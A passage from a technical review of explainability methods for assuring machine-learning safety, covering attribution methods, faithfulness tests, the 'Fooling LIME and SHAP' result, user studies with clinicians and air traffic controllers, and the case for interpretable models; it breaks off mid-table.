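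Suppose two models estimate the risk of a collision from speed and road surface. The input to explain is a fast car on a wet road, and the only reference case is a slow car on a dry road.

| Conditions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, dry | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fast, dry | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Slow, wet | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Fast, wet | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With two features, both weights in the formula are ½. For model A, the value for speed is ½(0.3 − 0.1) + ½(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.4, and the value for the wet road is ½(0.2 − 0.1) + ½(0.8 − 0.3) = 0.3. They add up to 0.7, the whole difference between 0.8 and 0.1. Model B has the same two values. But if the system warns the driver when the risk is above 0.45, model B triggers a warning for a fast car on a dry road and model A does not.

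Shapley values can help an engineer see which features contributed to a component's output or, when averaged over many outputs, which features affect its outputs most. They don't show how the features combine. Exact values also take a lot of computation, since 25 features have about 34 million subsets, so SHAP software usually approximates them.

### Counterfactuals and a fault in the training data

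A counterfactual is an altered input, as close as possible to the original, that produces a different output. It can help an engineer judge how easily a component's decision changes and whether a feature that shouldn't matter can change it.

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained to predict whether an intensive care patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. It gave one 78-year-old patient a score of 0.93, where a score above 0.5 means ventilation should continue. A search program found that five changes to the inputs, including a successful breathing trial and a lower pressure setting, would reduce the score to 0.44. Jia and colleagues take the need for five changes as a sign of robustness for this patient. However, such programs don't always find the smallest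 change, so fewer than five might be enough. The program also kept age and gender fixed to make its suggestions realistic, so it could not show whether the score depended on them.

The same study documents a fault that an explanation helped to expose. Some patients in the hospital records had needed their breathing tube back within 48 hours, possibly because doctors had removed it too early. The team wasn't sure whether to train on these patients, so it trained one version of the network with them and one without. The two versions differed only slightly in overall accuracy. The team then picked a patient on whom they disagreed. The correct answer was to continue ventilation, but the version trained on the failed removals indicated that the patient was ready to come off the ventilator.

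To find out why, the team used influence functions, which estimate how the loss L on a test case z_test would change if training had given slightly more weight to a training case z. The estimate is

−∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. This avoids retraining the network once for every patient in the data. Of the 15 training cases that did most to worsen the prediction, three were failed removals. Among the most influential failed removals, more worsened the prediction than improved it. The team left these patients out of the final version.

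This is useful evidence, but the team already suspected these patients and had found the wrong output by comparing the two versions directly. The explanation linked the error to the suspect records in only one patient's case, so it didn't show that leaving those records out would reduce dangerous errors overall. The team would have to compare both versions on many patients to show that.

### Concepts and a network's internal parts

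Because heat maps don't show what a highlighted region means, other methods look for concepts inside the network. To use one of them, TCAV, an engineer collects images that contain a concept, such as crossing stripes, and images that don't. A simple classifier learns to separate the network's internal responses to the two sets, which gives a direction that represents stripes. TCAV then measures how often a small step in that direction would raise the score for "pedestrian". This helps check whether the detector relies on crossings, but only if somebody thought of crossings beforehand.

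Dictionary learning doesn't require a list of concepts. It approximates each internal response z as a combination of a few directions from a large set,

z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + xₙdₙ,

with most of the coefficients x equal to zero. Researchers then look at the images in which each direction is most active and try to name what they have in common. This could reveal cues that nobody suspected, although the names are human interpretations and may be wrong. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts that methods like these can succeed on an ordinary network but argues that they carry no guarantee, because ordinary training optimises only for prediction.

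### Measuring faithfulness by deletion

The usual way to measure faithfulness is to delete the features that an explanation ranks as important and see whether the output changes. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) divides each image into 196 patches and blanks them out one at a time, first from most to least important and then in the opposite order. If the explanation is faithful, the network's performance should fall quickly in the first order and slowly in the second. The score is the difference between the areas under the two performance curves, so a random ranking would score about zero. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the paper's own method, BiCAM, scored 0.38 and an older method, attention rollout, scored 0.27.

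However, a network may perform worse on a photograph with blank squares because the image is unlike anything in its training data, rather than because the squares cover important evidence. The test can also miss features that matter. If either a pedestrian's head or legs would be enough for a detection, deleting the head alone changes little, even if the network normally uses both.

Many newer networks create a further problem because they tolerate missing image patches well. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) studied vision transformers, which split an image into patches and combine information across them. It used a related test called faithfulness correlation, which checks whether changes in the output match the importance that the explanation assigns to the altered pixels. Across 10 networks and 14 explanation methods, the scores were indistinguishable from noise.

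The results of such tests also depend on their settings. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate benchmark that altered 224 features at a time, less than half a percent of the pixels in each image, and repeated this only 20 times per image. The test barely distinguished between methods, but the paper limits this conclusion to the settings used. The BiCAM experiment deleted whole patches in order, which changes far more of the image, and it did separate the methods.

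### The 2018 randomisation checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested heat maps by changing the network rather than deleting parts of the image. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, working back from the output towards the input, and drew a new heat map after each step. Randomizing all the parameters erases everything the network learned, so the heat maps should look very different if they reflect what the network computes.

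Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided GradCAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, gave almost the same maps even when every layer was random. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the team randomised several parts of the network, but whether each pixel counted for or against the label soon bore no relation to the original map. Someone who judged the map by eye could easily have missed this change.

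The second check used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced very similar pictures.

Later work supported part of this result and qualified it. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave gradients unmodified responded to randomised parameters, but noted that the results depend on how the parameters are randomised. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites evidence that the results also depend on the data. An engineer has good reason to reject a method that fails the check on the network being inspected, but a method that passes may still rank the wrong pixels highest,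 because passing shows only that its map depends on the parameters in some way.

### Heat maps on newer networks

The 2026 transfer benchmark compared 13 explanation methods on eight image networks, using the same 1,000 photographs. A method that did well on one network often did poorly on another. The average correlation between the method rankings on different networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. An engineer therefore has to test a method on the candidate itself instead of relying on its reputation from older networks.

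The benchmark also shows how much the measure matters. One measure counts how often the brightest point of the map falls inside a box around the object. A stricter one calculates how much of the heat falls on the object's exact outline. Grad-CAM gave these results:

| Network | Brightest point inside the box | Heat on the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, an older type of network | 98% | 58% |
| Swin-B, a vision transformer | 100% | 51% |
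| EfficientViT-B2, a vision transformer | 55% | 27% |
| Random map, for comparison | 61% | 18% |

The objects are mostly large and central, so even a random point usually falls inside the box. The benchmark applied the stricter measure to six of the methods, and none of them placed more than 60% of its heat on the object. The maps may still be faithful. If a network recognises bears by the snow, a faithful map should put most of its heat on the snow. Such measures can't distinguish a poor map from an accurate map of a network that relies on the background.

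Some explanation methods pass the output score back through the network, dividing it among the units in each layer so that the total stays the same. When researchers apply existing versions to newer vision transformers, the total sometimes falls to zero or grows several times too large, although the resulting map of pixel scores still looks sensible. *HiLRP* prevents these errors on several types of transformer. The brightest point on its map fell on the object in 97% of EfficientViT images, but the same paper notes that a fixed blob in the centre of the image also does very well on this measure. A correct total also doesn't prove that the method has divided it correctly among the pixels.

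### Hiding a biased model from LIME and SHAP

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that a dishonest supplier could make a biased model look harmless. They built classifiers that decided entirely by race or gender, then disguised them. The disguise works because LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial inputs, which software can often tell apart from real ones. The table gives the share of test cases in which the explanation ranked a harmless feature first instead of race or gender.

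| Data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants in Florida | 100% | 84% |
| Crime rates in US communities | 100% | 100% |
| German loan applicants | 91% | 85% |

On real test cases, the classifiers built to fool LIME always made the same decisions as the original biased ones, but those built to fool SHAP did so only 75–91% of the time. With two harmless features instead of one, the success rate against SHAP fell to 67% for the defendants and 71% for the communities.

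*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such attacks. A simpler check is for the buyer to compare a component's decisions between groups. This would have exposed the disguised classifiers' bias without an explanation method, because they still treated groups very differently on real cases. Even with an honest supplier, LIME and SHAP partly describe how a component behaves on inputs it will never receive in use.

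### Why methods disagree

Of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% said they encountered conflicting explanations in their everyday work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) says that when explanations conflict, practitioners have little evidence about which to trust, if any. It proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree more often, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

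Two explanation methods can disagree and both be right, because they measure different things. Suppose a detector's score depends only on brightness, and is 0.2 for a black image and 0.8 at the actual brightness. Integrated Gradients, with the black image as its reference, attributes the whole difference of 0.6 to brightness. But the score may have peaked at a lower brightness and now be falling. The plain gradient would then be negative, because making the image slightly brighter would lower the score.

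*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) turned this observation into a general result about methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the values it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output on reference data. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of each feature, the value assigned to each feature depends only on that feature's effect.

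An engineer might use feature attributions, such as those from SHAP or Integrated Gradients, to decide whether a component's output rises or falls as a feature increases, or whether a feature that should be irrelevant affects the output. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no rule for deciding this from the attribution values alone is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. The component may still depend on a feature whose attribution is zero, and increasing a feature with a positive attribution may not raise the output.

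The theorem concerns guarantees over all models of a given kind, so SHAP may still work well on a particular model, as it does for linear models. But the team also found mistaken conclusions in experiments on eight standard datasets. It recommends stating the question precisely and then running the component many times. To find out whether brightness matters, an engineer can vary the brightness of many real images and record how the score changes.

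Retraining a model can also make explanations disagree. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* notes that even faithful explanations can be arbitrary, because equally accurate models may work in different ways. A map showing that a detector relies on people's outlines may not apply after the detector is retrained. Jia and colleagues therefore recommend producing new explanations whenever developers update a model.

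### Internal analysis of a landing system

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a network that locates the four corners of a runway in a camera image (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, 2026). Other software can use the corners to calculate the aircraft's position. The team interprets EASA's 2024 guidance to mean that developers should monitor how a system represents the situation internally, as well as its inputs and outputs.

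The team described the network's internal responses with 512 directions, which it calls atoms, using eight at a time. This reproduced more than 90% of the variation in the responses. The runway images came from two simulators and two satellite services, which differ in visual style. The team classed an atom as "content" if it was active about equally often in images from all four sources, and as "style" otherwise. It set the cutoff so that half of the atoms were content. Content atoms tended to respond to threshold markings, runway edges and the horizon, while style atoms responded to features such as the texture of a simulator's graphics.

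To estimate how much the network relied on each atom, the team multiplied the atom's average activity by its weight in the network's final step. Content atoms accounted for 81.7% of the total. In a second network, trained from scratch rather than starting from one already trained on other images, the share was 79.8%, a difference within the variation between training runs. However, the second network's typical error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. An engineer could not have identified the better network from this measure, but an ordinary accuracy test made the choice easy.

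The team also built a runtime monitor that rejects an image if too few of the relevant atoms are active. They tested it on images cropped to remove all of the runway's corners. The monitor used only 34 of the 512 atoms and distinguished images with the runway from those without it with an AUROC of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Content atoms made up 78% of the 34.

A missing runway is a gross error, and the study did not test whether the monitor can detect smaller ones. According to Valentin and colleagues, an error of more than two pixels can put the calculated position off by hundreds of metres. The average error was above 1.9 pixels in half of the test images, so inaccurate estimates of a visible runway matter at least as much as missing runways. The study also did not test whether the monitor can detect when the network locates the wrong one of two parallel runways. About 64% of the images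 came from airports with parallel runways. A coloured mark in the corner of the image indicated which runway the network should find, but the team excluded that corner from its analysis of the atoms.

If all four sources mostly show clear skies, an atom that responds to clear sky would be labelled as content. The team has not yet removed individual atoms to see whether the estimated corners move, so the reliance figures are not direct evidence of cause and effect. Still, the monitor can report which expected runway features are missing, which a general alarm for unusual images cannot do.

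### Explanations as evidence in an assurance case

Jia and colleagues argue that explanations can support specific claims in an assurance case. For their ventilator network, the main claim is that it predicts in good time when a patient is ready to come off the machine. They divide this into claims about the data, the choice of model, its training and its validation. They justify the choice of model by citing the network's AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, a simpler method that people can interpret directly. The influence functions support the claim about training by giving a reason to exclude the failed removals.

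Explanations contribute most to validation. The team used DeepLIFT to support one claim, that the network relies on factors that make medical sense. DeepLIFT compares the network's response to a patient with its response to a reference case and divides the difference among the features. Averaged over the dataset, the highest-ranked features were the patient's level of sedation, the oxygen concentration, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Age, gender and ethnicity scored close to zero. Clinicians and published guidance on weaning patients broadly supported the ranking. This is a sensible use of explanations, since doctors can't write a complete specification of readiness for weaning but can recognise a ranking that makes no sense. It doesn't establish whether such rankings lead to better decisions at the bedside.

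The low scores for age, gender and ethnicity don't prove that the network ignores these features. An average can hide a strong effect in a small group of patients. DeepLIFT values, like SHAP values, add up to the difference between a prediction and the prediction for a reference input, so a feature that matches the reference can score zero even if the network uses it. The team could test for an effect more directly by changing only the recorded ethnicity in many patients' data and counting how often the prediction changes.

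Jia and colleagues support another claim, that the network is robust, with the counterfactuals for one patient, and they mark that part of the argument as incomplete. Their assurance case also includes a claim that each explanation method was a reasonable choice. That claim needs a separate test on the network in question, because rankings of methods transfer poorly between networks. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable evidence but cannot assure safety by themselves, and that a hospital would often need clinical trials as well.

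*Explainable AI* (Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, 2026) more ambitiously compares explanation to inspecting a structure, which can reveal why it might fail before it does. Engineers would check explanations against physical laws, study how they change under extreme conditions, and treat inconsistent explanations as a sign that the model is uncertain. The paper also warns that explanations can create a false sense of understanding, so engineers must test their faithfulness and stability. Such tests are harder than calibrating an instrument that measures cracks in metal, because an inspector can try the instrument on cracks of known size, while researchers have few realistic networks whose workings they already know.

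### No bound on behaviour elsewhere

An engineer may learn nothing about a component's other outputs from an explanation of one output, even if the explanation is perfectly faithful. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves this for several common methods. The paper starts with every function that the component could be, given what the engineer already knows about it. Seeing one output rules out the functions that would have given a different one, and an explanation may rule out more. The paper calls the explanation informative if ruling out these additional functions leaves fewer possible patterns of outputs on other inputs.

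If the engineer knows only that the component is a differentiable function, a gradient is not informative in this sense, because the function can have that slope at one point and then bend in any direction. SHAP values and anchors are also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the results hold for any finite number of them. The proofs cover tabular data, such as sensor readings, but not images, which are unlikely to be easier.

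Explanations become informative when the engineer also knows that the component is simple or changes smoothly. Suppose a detector's score is 0.8, it reports a pedestrian above 0.5, and the gradient shows the score falling by 0.01 for each extra metre of distance. If the slope can change by at most 0.001 per metre, then after t more metres the score is at least

0.8 − 0.01t − 0.0005t²,

which stays above 0.5 for about 16 metres, provided nothing else changes. Without the limit on the slope, the gradient guarantees nothing even one metre away.

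Some explanations include a claim about a region of inputs. If a counterfactual is the closest input with a different output, every closer input must keep the original output. But showing that it is the closest requires the same kind of proof as showing local robustness, and a search program doesn't provide one.

Explanations are more useful for rejecting a component than for accepting one. If a heat map suggests that a detector relies on zebra crossings, an engineer can check by photographing people on roads without them, and a few dozen pictures may be enough to confirm the fault. Even if a thousand heat maps all highlight the pedestrians, the detector could still fail on the next image. To bound how often it fails, the engineer needs tests that represent the operating conditions, or a proven limit on how sharply the detector's output can change.

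## Do explanations help the people who approve or operate the component?

In interviews, certification experts mostly said they expect explanations to help developers find faults and to add a little to the evidence for safety, but interviews don't measure whether explanations improve approval decisions. In controlled experiments with operators and other users, explanations sometimes made a system more appealing but rarely made people better at catching its mistakes.

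### What certification experts expect

For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), Fresz, Göbels and colleagues interviewed 15 experts about explanation methods, often called explainable AI or XAI. The experts all knew about both AI certification and explanation methods, and all came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The team recruited them through its own contacts.

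The experts had used explanations successfully to find errors in models, check whether a model's behaviour was plausible and understand their data. Many chose SHAP because it is free and easy to use, although they knew its weaknesses. Other projects had failed because the intended audience couldn't understand the explanations or had no time to study them. The experts disagreed about the role of explanations in certification. Some expected them to matter little, since authorities can set limits on measured performance instead. Others, especially those who had found faults using explanations, wanted them to count as a small piece of evidence alongside tests and formal proofs. Almost all the experts doubted that anyone can truly measure explainability, at least without user studies.

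Two of the experts worried about false evidence. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, but they assume that the evidence is correct. A manufacturer could fabricate a reassuring explanation, as Slack and colleagues did with LIME and SHAP, or unknowingly submit a false one because the explanation method was unfaithful. Either manufacturers would have to guarantee their explanations, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible at present, or certifiers would have to examine how each explanation was produced, which takes deep knowledge of the methods.

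Decker, Gross and colleagues (2023) interviewed 36 people from Siemens, startups, technical associations and research institutes for *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle*. At most five were safety or certification engineers. Some interviewees thought authorities should test a component as a black box, on data its developers have never seen, and would not need to understand how it works. Others expected authorities to demand that developers understand their models in depth. The interviewees thought explanations helped to find errors and support audits, but could not establish a safety claim alone. They also reported that safety engineers did not yet know the explanation methods.

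Interviews are a good way to learn how certifiers work, including gaps such as the unchecked evidence. But they don't reliably measure how often explanations lead to the right decision, because people remember the faults they found and don't know about the ones they missed. Fresz and colleagues argue that more interviews would have added little, since the main opinions converged, but agreement is weaker evidence when it comes from people in the same professional circles. Neither team tried a direct test, in which certifiers would assess several components, some with known faults, and only half of the certifiers would receive explanations.

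### Simulatability and the apartment experiments

Someone who understands a model should be able to say what it will do. Researchers call this simulatability and test it by asking people to predict the model's output for a new input. A successful explanation therefore makes the model more predictable to people. However, people may be able to predict a model's output without knowing whether it will be right, as with a detector that always reports "no pedestrian".

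*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight features, and some participants saw its formula while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model. In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

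People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. Following the model would have made their estimates more accurate, but they followed it no more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight features.

The team also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

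The formula showed what had gone wrong, since the two extra bathrooms had added $700,000. Participants seem to have overlooked the odd layout because they had too much information to take in. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. This experiment also measured how far participants moved from their first estimate towards the model's prediction. Someone who first guessed $800,000, saw a prediction of $1 million and settled on $900,000 had moved halfway. On average, participants moved about as far for the simple, clear model as for the complex, opaque one.

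In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a message that pointed out unusual apartments. Among them, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared, but seeing it still brought no advantage. Such a message resembles the checks for unfamiliar inputs that engineers add to neural networks, and it doesn't require any explanation of the model.

These participants were not professionals, and their wrong answers harmed nobody. But the formula was completely faithful and much simpler than anything an engineer could show for a large network.

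### Clinicians with biased or wrong advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays and judged the likely causes. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a standard model, and others came from models the team had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations in the form of heat maps on the X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how many percentage points it rose or fell with AI.

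| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan article, that some of the heat maps for the biased models highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density. Even so, the heat maps recovered only about 2.3 of the lost points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps may have made matters slightly worse or may have recovered more than half of the loss. The heat maps therefore did not solve the problem, although the experiment does not rule out that they helped.

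A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which heat maps also added little. The neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with 82.5% accuracy by themselves, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad heat maps. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (16%), including this one, as having a low risk of bias.

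Any explanation has to overcome people's strong tendency to accept a machine's advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

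### Air traffic controllers

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested 11 experienced controllers and 10 students in a simulator in Toulouse. An algorithm proposed new routes for aircraft about to come too close to each other. One display showed only the proposal, while another added a map of the alternatives, with safe routes in green and unsafe ones in red. Brain recordings indicated that the map reduced mental effort. The map also made the controllers more willing to use the tool, but they did not think it would improve their work more than the plain display would. In interviews, the experienced controllers preferred the plain display and worried that the map could hide important information.

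The experiment did not test whether the map helped controllers reject a bad proposal. If the map didn't help with this, their greater willingness to use the tool could make operations less safe.

Westin, Borst and colleagues varied the amount of explanation in simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, reported in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. The controllers saw a recommended heading alone, the heading with a diagram of safe and unsafe directions, or both with text stating the intended distance between the aircraft. More explanation had no significant overall effect on whether they accepted the advice. Its effect seemed to depend on the distance each controller preferred. In one Swedish scenario, the advice aimed for about 10.5 nautical miles, roughly twice the legal minimum. With the fullest explanation, controllers who normally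 left a similar distance changed the resulting distance by a median of 1.05 miles, compared with 3.24 miles for the others.

Westin and colleagues conclude that an explanation should help people decide whether advice suits the situation, even if they then reject it. This is a good reason not to judge explanations by how often people accept the advice. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), drawing on earlier research, adds that air traffic controllers need explanations when they have to document a decision, but are less likely to want them when the advice matches their own plan.

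*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, November 2026) reports a preliminary study in which controllers used a display to diagnose a system's faults. The controllers thought aloud while they watched two programs direct simulated traffic. For each aircraft, the display highlighted the other aircraft that had influenced the program's decision. The controllers noticed that a rule-based program called Hawk treated one aircraft as a risk because another was catching up with it at only 12 knots, and they judged this overcautious. The second program, Falcon, plans routes for many aircraft together. The controllers found it harder to interpret, even though it displayed its complete plans.

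Procter and colleagues did not compare these controllers with others who lacked the display, so nobody knows how many of the faults they would have noticed without it. A neural network would probably be harder to explain than Hawk, which follows written rules, or Falcon, which searches for efficient plans.

### Foreseeing a language model's mistakes

People also learn what to expect from a system by using it, without any explanation. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested how far such expectations can be trusted. They gave 32 language models addition problems, anagrams, geography and science questions, and tasks such as reformatting text. People judged how difficult the questions were in one study and checked the models' answers in another.

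The models failed more often on questions that people considered difficult, so human expectations were somewhat useful. But the models also failed on easy questions, and people often accepted wrong answers. The team looked for a range of difficulty in which the models made few mistakes and people caught most of those they made. It found one only for easy additions and many of the anagrams, where answers are simple to check. So for most tasks, human judgements of difficulty did not define a validity envelope. Larger models with more training in following instructions gave more correct answers, but they declined to answer less often and gave plausible wrong answers instead.

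The newest models in the study are from 2023, so its error rates are out of date. Most participants were not experts, and the study left out models that use elaborate reasoning or external tools.

Greater capability can even make a model less reliable in use, if it misleads people about what the model can do. Suppose model A can answer only arithmetic questions, while model B can also do multivariable calculus but fails at the simpler single-variable kind. After a few trials, people use A only for arithmetic, and it is always right. They conclude that B can do all mathematics, give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, and get wrong answers to a third of them. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, express this as

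performance in use = Σ h(x|f) t(x, f(x)),

where h(x|f) is the share of uses that people devote to question x after trying model f, and t is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An ordinary benchmark fixes the shares in advance, so it cannot detect this effect.

Vafa and colleagues measured how people generalise by showing them a model's answer to one question and asking whether it changed what they expected of the model on another. They collected 18,972 such judgements. When mistakes had serious consequences, the largest models tended to do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would have given them, because a few good answers had made people overconfident.

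Later results suggest that expertise helps people predict when a model will be accurate. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models predicted the outcomes of scientific experiments more accurately on tasks that human experts had rated as easier and more feasible. The models' own ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. But *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent writing and citations can keep evaluators from noticing factual errors in a model's answers. It may therefore be better to ask experts to forecast a model's accuracy before they see its output.

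### Could better presentation or training help?

Poor results might be due to confusing displays or untrained users. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means, and one of the certification experts recommended training users in explanation methods. Some evidence supports this. The apartment experiments went better when people made their own estimates first, and the air traffic controllers could diagnose Hawk because the display used a concept from their daily work. The medical imaging review describes an experiment with 118 people in which counterfactual explanations led to better understanding and more trust than two other methods, one of which was LIME.

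But that experiment used non-experts, and more trust is only an improvement if the model is reliable enough to justify it. Experience reduced the radiologists' errors but came nowhere near eliminating them. Better presentation can probably make explanations more useful, but a supplier who relies on this should demonstrate it with trained operators, using mistakes the component has actually made.

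Such a trial also has to count the correct advice that people reject. Suppose a component gives wrong advice in 100 of 10,000 cases. An explanation helps operators catch 20 more of these errors, but also leads them to reject an extra 1% of the correct advice, which is 99 cases. If a missed error could cause a collision and a needless rejection only delays a flight, the explanation is worth having. If a rejection means switching to a riskier manual procedure, it may not be. An experiment in which a third or half of the advice is wrong would make the explanation look much better, because operators would have many more errors to catch and less correct advice to reject.

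## Should engineers choose an interpretable model or put safeguards around an opaque one?

Post-hoc explanations can misrepresent how a model works, and they often give little help to the people who rely on them. Engineers can avoid depending on them by choosing a model simple enough to read directly, or by accepting an opaque one and designing the rest of the system to limit the harm from its mistakes. An interpretable model is the better choice where it performs well enough, which is most likely when the inputs are a few meaningful measurements. For tasks that depend on cameras, safeguards are usually more promising, but they need a safe state the system can enter, and their way of detecting danger must not share the opaque model's weaknesses.

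### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable by design. She describes an explanation of an opaque model as a second model that imitates the first. She reasons that a perfect imitation could replace the original, so the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and users don't know which ones. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong.

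A model built to explain an opaque one could match all its outputs and still misrepresent how it produces them. For example, a model that predicts reoffending might use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in US data. A second model could imitate it fairly well using race alone, but its explanation, "predicted to be arrested because of race", would be wrong because the original model does not use race.

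Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" is too strong for explanations that cover only part of a model's behaviour. For example, a proof that a detector gives the same output when an image gets slightly brighter is correct, even though it could not replace the detector. But it leaves the rest of the detector's behaviour unexplained, so the practical problem remains.

Simple models also give users fewer chances to make mistakes. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain an error. If errors are independent, the share for 130 entries would be 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

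These benefits go mainly to developers and certifiers, who have time to study a model. In the apartment experiments, people who could see a simple formula were no better at catching its mistakes than people who could not.

### Accuracy on tabular data

Rudin calls it a "myth" that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. One of her examples is a list of three rules that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from one Florida county, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS. However, COMPAS is opaque because its maker keeps it secret. Experts designed it from surveys, without machine learning, so matching its accuracy doesn't show that rules can match a neural network.

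An algorithm called CORELS found the three rules by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. This setting would discard a rule that prevented a dangerous mistake in one case out of 1,000, so a safety engineer would have to lower λ or count dangerous errors more heavily. Either change may lead to a longer list of rules.

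Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable models helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. This is a good reason to try an interpretable model early, even if an opaque one later replaces it. But a difference of 1% can be large in safety work. If one detector misses 1% of obstacles and another misses 2%, the second could cause twice as many accidents.

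Rudin's theoretical argument is about the "Rashomon set", all the models whose accuracy is close to the best. If this set is large, it probably includes a simple model. Rudin suspects that large sets are common but doesn't prove it. The size of the set also depends on what counts as close. Thousands of models may come within one percentage point of the best, but very few within a thousandth of a point.

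The most successful interpretable models for tables of data are generalised additive models. They have the form

g(prediction) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d),

where g is a fixed function that converts the prediction to a suitable scale, and each f_j is a curve that shows the contribution of one feature. An engineer can plot every curve and check, for example, that higher speed never lowers the predicted risk of a collision. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes these models as very powerful when many small decision trees supply the curves. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) work this way, and can add charts for pairs of features, such as speed and road surface.

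*TabArena* (2025) introduced a public benchmark that compares methods on 51 datasets. It ranks them by Elo rating, as in chess. A method that leads another by D points is expected to beat it on a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the datasets. The table gives results from October 2026, which *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) published with its own model. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was, on average, on the same dataset.

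| Method | Elo rating | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, an opaque pretrained model | 1,957 | 4% |
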